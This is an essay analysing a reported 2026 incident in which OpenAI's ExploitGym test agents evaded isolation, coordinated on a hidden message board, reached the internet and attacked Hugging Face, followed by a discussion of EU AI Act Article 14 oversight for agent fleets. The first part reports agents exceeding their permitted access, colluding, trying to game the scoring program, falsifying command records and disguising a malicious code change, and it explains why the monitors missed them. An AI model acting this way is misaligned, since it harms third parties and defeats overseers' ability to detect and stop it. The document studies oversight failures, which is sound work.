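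## The July 2026 incident at OpenAI, when supposedly separate agents worked together

Independence matters among the agents as well as among their checkers. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents at once on ExploitGym, which measures whether AI agents can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

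Most of what the public knows about the incident comes from two reports that appeared on 26 August, a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research wrote the second. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they accepted free use of its models. OpenAI decided which dates they could study and could remove non-public information. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or confirm the claims in its report.

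### A test with impossible tasks

ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of these were probably impossible. The agents rarely gave up on the 198. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these tasks made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and collaborate.

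The agents looked for ways to cheat. Hugging Face believed they were trying to get the test's solutions, according to a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that most of them were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. They already had a way to produce the answers, but they expected the program to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

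### What people knew, and when

The agents left messages for one another on a shared server that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI's report gives these dates.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew |
|---|---|---|
| **12 May** | One agent left a note asking others for a missing file | OpenAI reports no sighting this early |
| **Late May** | Agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
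| **26–27 June** | Agents gained administrator access to the server | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the test need not stop |
| **4–5 July** | Their traffic crashed the server | A second alert led to a security investigation. Staff rebuilt the server, which erased the board |
| **7–8 July** | Agents in new runs set up another board and reached the internet again | OpenAI had approved the restart |
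| **11–13 July** | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut them out |
| **16 July** | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without naming OpenAI |
| **19 July** | Agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems | A third alert led OpenAI to stop ExploitGym |
| **20 July** | | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack |

Hugging Face was the first to tell the public. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents and says the company detected and analysed the intrusion largely with AI of its own. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced some of them because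 of the attack, a detail that Willison (2026) calls his favourite in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

At OpenAI, software raised all three alerts, and people noticed the message board in late May. But the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the board or understand its significance. The people who approved the restart therefore lacked information that some of their colleagues had had for more than a month.

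OpenAI could also have learned more from its monitors, which are AI models that read the reasoning agents write down as they work. They covered many of its training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. The evidence was fairly obvious, since one agent wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI had already used the incident to improve its monitoring.

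### What independence was worth

Independence between agents is a constraint in Ashby's sense, and it saves an overseer much work. Suppose each of a hundred agents can work on the task, ask for help, give up or cheat. If no agent affects the others, the overseer needs to prepare for only these four cases and can check each agent against them in turn. If the agents work together, the right response to one may depend on what the other 99 are doing, so the overseer may have to consider up to 4¹⁰⁰ joint patterns (about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, or 200 bits).

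A hundred separate agents can also show all of those patterns, but the overseer can ignore the patterns because the group's total harm is just the sum of the harm each agent does. This shortcut fails once the agents communicate, much as it does for Ashby's machine with 50 dials when every dial affects every part.

The figure of 4¹⁰⁰ is an upper limit. If harm can come only from pairs of agents, there are 4,950 pairs with 16 combinations each, or 79,200 cases. Many patterns also need the same response, and an order to stop every agent works against every pattern.

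Communication also made the agents more capable. Suppose a break-in takes six steps, and an agent has a 10 per cent chance of managing each one. An agent working alone completes all six about once in a million attempts, so the chance that at least one of 1,200 separate agents gets in is about 1 in 830. If the agents share every success, only one of the 1,200 has to manage each step, and the break-in is practically certain. Testing one agent at a time would badly underestimate what such a group can do.

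METR found that the agents reached some milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them so that agents with other tasks could use them. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the rest. Still, the group never found a general way to fool the scoring program in the days METR studied. METR also could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

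Coordination can make a group easier to notice because its members do similar things. If a hundred agents all copy one leader, they show only four joint patterns. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60 per cent of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent took part. An overseer watching the agents as a group could have seen this without following any one of them, but nobody had that job. OpenAI has since begun drafting rules that make unauthorised coordination between agents a reason for escalation.

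### Stopping takes one bit

Telling a test to stop or continue takes at most one bit, and the person who decides doesn't have to understand the agents. OpenAI's on-call staff had this choice on 27 June. They knew about the message board and let the test continue. Stopping it would have been an adequate response, but they misjudged whether the situation called for it. People have the same difficulty with permission prompts.

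An accident on 12 July gives some idea of what stopping the agents deliberately could have achieved. At about 01:30 UTC many of them stopped at once, including all 11 that METR's analysis ranked as the main coordinators of the attack. METR doesn't know why but suspects some outside process ended them. Activity on the board then fell sharply, but the remaining agents still downloaded private source code from Hugging Face nearly a day later, so losing the main coordinators did not end the attack.

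The order also has to come in time. On 19 July the alert went off at 12:03 UTC, and OpenAI began to stop the test at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of more of the company's machines.

A stop order also has to reach every copy, so it can be a one-bit message only if someone has already kept an accurate list of what is running. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything using the research model's family was shut down, but they later found one more version, which was little used, and shut it down on 29 July.

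After the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The agents read the secrets two hours and 40 minutes after the alert of 19 July, so if that alert had triggered this rule, the test would probably have stopped before then. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody responds. The rule is good as long as severe alerts are rare. If staff receive dozens of false alarms a day, they may start dismissing them as readily as users approve commands.

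### The August and September pauses

In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding them for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and the largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The company moved staff to security and alignment work, and wrote that the changes came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research".

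The pause gave OpenAI time to repair its defences, but OpenAI could not use it to recover the four private code repositories that agents had taken from Hugging Face. Stopping agents also does not remove what they leave behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found key material from the earlier intrusion and used it to regain administrator access.

A model can also keep habits it learned before the pause. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them, and some earned rewards for doing so. OpenAI erased the old messages when it rebuilt the server in early July, but the model had learned from training in which agents used such a message board. Its agents had a new one running the day after testing resumed. Removing such a habit requires retraining the model and then checking that the retraining worked.

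OpenAI ordered a broader pause in September. An agent in a training run had reached an outside chatbot on 20 September despite restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. A pause this broad is disruptive because agents need tools for almost everything they do, and it could not take back anything the agent had already sent to the chatbot.

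OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Shelving the model kept it away from customers, but the same decision would not have prevented the July attack, because OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage. A shelved model can still cause harm if staff keep running it with tools inside the company.

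### Whose failure was it?

Much of the evidence supports the interpretation in the title of IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). Staff saw the message board twice before July, and monitors that read agents' reasoning existed but did not cover the test. Fixing either problem would not have required anyone to follow 1,200 agents. One person who understood what the board meant and had the authority to stop the test might have been enough.

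Better isolation would have been harder to achieve. After the crash, OpenAI blocked the weakness that had given agents administrator access and rebuilt the server. Less than two days after the new server came online, agents reached the internet again, then got further by exploiting previously unknown flaws. A company that relies on isolation alone has to find every such flaw before its agents do. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during testing.

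A more pessimistic answer is that people cannot control systems like this through a narrow channel at all. The best evidence for this is how hard it was to work out what had happened afterwards. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If they averaged 2 million tokens, one person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need about 65 years. The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, and these agents made errors that went uncaught for some time. These reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators.

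But stopping an attack takes far less information than explaining it. The 70,000 messages and files arrived at about ten a minute over five days, and reading a few would have shown that supposedly isolated agents were communicating. The July incident is therefore stronger evidence against the way OpenAI ran its tests than against low-bandwidth control in general.

The incident is less reassuring about future agents. One of METR's investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that might be the last. These agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and when METR saw them reason about tampering with their transcripts, they were trying to fool the scoring program, not people. But one agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. About 7 per cent of the transcripts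 also contained false records of the commands agents had run, though the ones METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. If agents learned to falsify records well and used this against the monitors, people might not receive the alert that tells them to stop the test.

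## A legal duty of human oversight: Article 14 of the EU AI Act

OpenAI wrote its own rules for pausing agents after the July incident and can change them. In the European Union, Article 14 of the 2024 AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for systems the Act classes as high-risk. A company with hundreds of agents needs to know whether the article requires people to look at the agents' decisions or lets them set goals and limits and leave the decisions to machines.

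### What the overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. The main duty falls on the provider, the company that develops a system or puts it on the market, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight must prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which are the law's essential variables in Ashby's sense. Article 14 does not cover an owner's financial losses, such as when an agent pays double for printer paper.

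The company that uses the system is the deployer. The provider must supply the system in a form that enables the deployer's overseers to do five things:

- understand its abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and detect anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
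- intervene in its operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The list does not include setting goals. The provider decides what the system is for before the overseers start watching it, so the overseers are more like the mechanics in Ashby's building than like his goal-setter.

Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A more autonomous system therefore calls for stronger measures, but it also tends to make more decisions, which leaves people less time for each one. The provider can build measures into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or both. Software, including another AI model, can therefore do part of the oversight, but the overseers must be human.

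The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out deployers' own duties. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

### When the duty starts, and for which systems

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses of AI listed in Annex III of the Act, such as education and employment. An amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* explains. The preamble to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation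 (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national systems for checking compliance. The amending law did not change the wording of Article 14. Some papers still give the old date, including Telukunta and colleagues' 12 August 2026 paper on their CASE framework.

Many agents will never come under the duty. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not automatically high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, under certain EU safety laws, or if its provider intends it for one of the eight areas in Annex III. An agent that only buys printer paper fits neither description. The Commission has published draft guidelines on this classification, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

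### A fleet of 500 purchasing agents

Suppose a company has 500 agents that buy supplies and hire freelancers for short jobs. The hiring probably makes the system high-risk, because Annex III covers employment. Each agent makes 200 decisions a day, so together they make 100,000, and 1,000 of these are decisions to accept or reject a freelancer.

If people spent 30 seconds reviewing every decision, the company would need about 833 hours of work a day, or 104 people on eight-hour shifts without a break. They would probably still miss most of the harmful decisions, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands.

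The company could instead set limits that ordinary software enforces. An agent may spend up to €1,000 on an order, may use only approved suppliers, and may not consider an applicant's age or home address. Anything outside the limits waits for a person. People also check a random sample of the decisions that went through, and somebody who can stop the fleet is always on duty. The following numbers for a day's work are invented but plausible.

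| Task | Amount | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| **Decisions outside the limits** | 200, at 5 minutes each | 17 |
| **Random sample** | 400, at 5 minutes each | 33 |
| **Watching alarms, with power to stop the fleet** | one person, around the clock | 24 |
| **Total** | | 74 |

This takes less than a tenth of the time, and each decision that a person sees gets ten times as long.

The limits have to cover total spending as well as single orders, because an agent can spend €2,700 by placing three orders of €900. The sample will usually miss rare faults, as spot checks of code do. If one decision in 10,000 is bad, a bad decision appears in the sample about every 25 days, and by then the fleet has made 250 bad decisions.

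Speed also matters when people use the stop button. A fleet that works around the clock makes about 69 decisions a minute, so if people take half an hour to stop it, it makes about 2,100 more decisions in that time.

Checking totals can protect people's rights better than checking individual decisions. Suppose that half of the 1,000 applicants each day belong to one ethnic group and half to another, that the two groups are equally qualified, and that the agents reject 30 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second. Someone who reads the rejections one at a time may find a plausible reason for each. But the day's totals show the problem, since a fair process would produce a gap that large by chance on only about one day in 1,000. The amending law allows deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect bias.

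### Which words support this reading

The fifth paragraph of Article 14 requires people to review every decision for one use, which is the best evidence that the article does not require this generally. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule does not apply to police, migration, border and asylum work where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Applying it to the purchasing fleet would take 1,667 hours of review a day. Lawmakers wrote this rule for one use and introduced it with the words "in addition", so they presumably did not think that the other paragraphs already contained it.

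Article 14 requires that overseers be "enabled" to do five things "as appropriate and proportionate", so it concerns what they are able to do, and how much ability they need depends on the system. The first is to monitor the system's operation and detect anomalies, which people can do with alarms and totals. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources for oversight.

The phrase "in any particular situation" is the hardest to reconcile with a reading based on limits. If an overseer must be able to reverse the output in any particular situation, the company has to be able to find, explain and undo any one of the 100,000 decisions. Limits and a stop button do not provide this. A freelancer who complains about a rejection is entitled to more than being told that the fleet's overall rejection rate was normal. The company would need a usable record of each decision and a way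 to reverse it. It could, for instance, hold every order for an hour before sending it. About 4,200 orders would then be waiting at any time, and an overseer could cancel one or all of them.

The duty to interpret the output correctly also requires more than setting limits. An overseer who knows only that an agent stayed within its budget doesn't know why it chose one applicant over another. Article 14 therefore seems to require that people be able to examine and reverse any decision, but not that they examine every one. A company that set goals and limits but could not examine individual decisions would probably be breaking the law.

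Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that agents can meet even this standard. They call it naive to assume that people can follow an agent's relevant behaviour in real time, or that it is technically feasible to halt agents and reverse their actions. Emergency shutdown switches triggered by specific events work only if someone has foreseen those events. Undoing an agent's actions requires a safe state to return to, which does not always exist.

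These are serious problems for agents in general, but the purchasing fleet can avoid some of them. A person can press a stop button when something unforeseen happens, as long as they notice it. Stopping in a safe state is harder, because an agent that stops after buying flights for a conference but before booking the hotel leaves the trip half-booked. The designers would have to decide in advance which half-finished tasks the agents complete and which they cancel. They would have to plan for many more such tasks if an agent had wider powers, such as sending any email or running any program, and Gardhouse and colleagues' doubts apply more strongly to such an agent.

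They also argue that providers must specify oversight measures while deployers don't have to put them into practice. This seems too pessimistic. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the system's instructions for use, and it refers to their freedom to organise resources for "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". That wording makes sense only if deployers are expected to implement the measures. But if the instructions are vague, the deployer has little to implement. Gardhouse and colleagues add that a provider who builds agents on another company's model may not get enough information about the model to explain its behaviour.

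Official guidance may settle some of this. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has issued a *Human Oversight Guideline* based on the 2024 text of the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues expected European standards for the duties on high-risk systems by the end of 2026, but note that the standard on accuracy describes how to measure it without setting a minimum level. If the standard on oversight also sets no minimum, companies will still have to choose for themselves how many decisions to sample.

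### What it means to be in control

Whether the company with the 74-hour design is really in control depends on what control means. Chin and colleagues define it as the ability to set attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise by wanting it to happen. In their account, a person or group needs four things to be in control:

- the ability to set goals and change them later;
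- a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting;
- enough variety to deal with whatever gets in the way;
- sufficient agreement between the goals of the different parts.

On this definition, people can be in control without directing any machine. If the company's goal is to have parts in the warehouse at a fair price, it is in control as long as the parts keep arriving and it can change what it buys. If it loses control of one agent, it can stop that agent and phone the supplier. Chin and colleagues note more generally that losing control at a low level need not mean losing it at a higher one. Conversely, a company whose agents obey every instruction has still lost control if they have disrupted the market so badly that nobody will sell to it. People can lose control this way without any AI system gaining it.

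The definition is useful because it focuses on what people want to achieve, but it may be too permissive. If the agents got the company its parts on time but discriminated against freelancers, a director who had never set a goal about discrimination would still count as being in control. Article 14 protects people who did not choose the fleet's goals, so the test of control cannot be whether the company is satisfied.

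Telukunta and colleagues want inspectors to be able to test oversight. They assign individual agents, groups of agents, teams of people and agents, and whole fleets to four different disciplines, and they place human supervision under cybernetics. They adopt practitioners' idea that machines should absorb the variety while people set boundaries and answer for the consequences. To show compliance with Article 14, a company would document how much variety its people and tools can handle and how quickly it deals with urgent cases. This would be better evidence than an organisation chart that includes an oversight role, provided the company compared its capacity only with behaviour that puts health, safety or rights at risk.

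Their most practical proposal is to make the agents' freedom depend on their recent record. Website operators already use "error budgets", which set how much failure they will accept before they stop releasing new features. The purchasing company could set its budget at 1 per cent bad decisions. A week's sample of 2,800 decisions is enough to tell a rate of 1 per cent from 2 per cent. If the agents exceeded the budget, the company could cut their spending limit from €1,000 to €200, so that people decided more of the orders. But that might raise the number of referred decisions from 200 a day to 3,000, which would take 250 hours to review, and the extra work would arrive just when the agents were least reliable. Running fewer agents until the fault is fixed would avoid this but slow purchasing.

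### Seeing into the loop

Other researchers think setting boundaries is not enough. Mitchell and colleagues write that a human in the loop helps only if that person "can independently see into the loop". They cite evidence that checking outputs alone does not reliably catch AI systems' errors, and that agents can give misleading accounts of what they did. Yet experienced developers tend to treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do.

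For the purchasing fleet, the important word is "independently", because the agents' own records may hide their faults. The overseers can compare the sampled orders with bank statements and delivery notes, or phone a few of the rejected freelancers. These checks are why the table allows five minutes for each sampled decision.

Mitchell and colleagues also say that rules such as the AI Act list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether people can realistically do it at each decision. This criticism is fair for a design with 833 hours of clicking, but weaker for one in which people see 600 decisions a day and have time to think about them.

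In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) discuss "meaningful human control", a term the campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013 in the debate over autonomous weapons. Such control requires that people understand the system, can intervene effectively, and remain answerable for what it does. They propose a compromise based on risk, in which AI decides routine, low-risk matters alone, makes proposals under human supervision when the risk is moderate, and leaves the final decision to people when the risk is high.

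The company could apply this by letting agents buy paper and having a person decide on every freelancer. At five minutes each, the 1,000 hiring decisions would take 83 hours a day. The other tasks would bring the total to 157 hours, less than a fifth of the time needed to review everything. This goes further than Article 14 appears to require, but it would be a good use of people's time, because a freelancer who is unfairly rejected loses work, which is more serious than a poor choice of printer paper. The person would still need to see the daily totals, since human reviewers can be biased too.

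### Keeping the ability to change the goals

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) raises the strongest objection to control by goals alone. Even if no AI system rebels, people may keep the formal right to set goals but lose the knowledge, leverage or institutions they need to change them. In Chin and colleagues' summary of the paper, incentives could cause the economy, culture and states to each drift away from what people want, until people can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes.

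The purchasing company could reach this point in a few years. The human buyers have left, and nobody remembers which suppliers were honest. The suppliers have closed their sales offices and negotiate only with other companies' agents. The directors can still type in a new goal, such as buying only from firms that treat their workers well, but they can't find out which firms do, or whether the agents have complied. They also have a stop button, but pressing it would shut the factory within two days, so they don't press it when they hear that the fleet may be treating some freelancers unfairly. Every limit is in place and every report is normal, yet the directors have little control over anything that would be expensive to change.

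One reply is that this objection applies to a poor version of control by goals. Chin and colleagues say that control requires the ability to reset goals, and they count being unable to change them as one way to lose control. By their account, the directors have already lost control of their purchasing. This answers the objection by definition, but the directors still need some way to keep the ability to reset goals.

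People have also always depended on institutions they don't understand in detail. The owners of a large company can't do most of its employees' jobs, but they are protected because they can replace its managers with others. The purchasing company has similar protection if it can switch to a different provider's agents within a week. The protection is much weaker if all the providers use the same model, or if the terms of the contracts are available only to the current agents.

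A more useful reply is that companies can practise. Every few months the directors could change a goal, check from outside sources whether the purchases changed, and measure how long the change took. They could also stop the fleet for a day to find out what breaks. Telukunta and colleagues recommend such drills, in which engineers cause faults on purpose to see whether the safeguards work. Mitchell and colleagues argue for keeping up overseers' skills, which the company could do by having people handle one order in 1,000 from start to finish. At ten minutes each, 100 orders a day would take about 17 hours, or the work of two people. These two buyers could not replace the fleet, but they would know the suppliers and could train others.

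Article 14 gives some support to these practices. Overseers must be able to decide not to use the system, which is almost impossible if the company can't survive two days without its agents. A regulator could reasonably ask to see a working fallback. But the amending law weakened the Act's requirement that companies ensure their staff understand AI well enough. Companies now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

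The objection is harder to answer when applied to whole societies, because Article 14 applies to one system at a time. If a thousand companies each keep a stop button that none can afford to press, all of them may comply with the law while people's influence over the economy declines. Competition makes this worse, because a company that pays human buyers it rarely needs has higher costs than a rival that doesn't. Drills and spare human capacity are therefore unlikely to last unless every competitor is required to maintain them, just as all banks must hold capital against losses that most of them never suffer.
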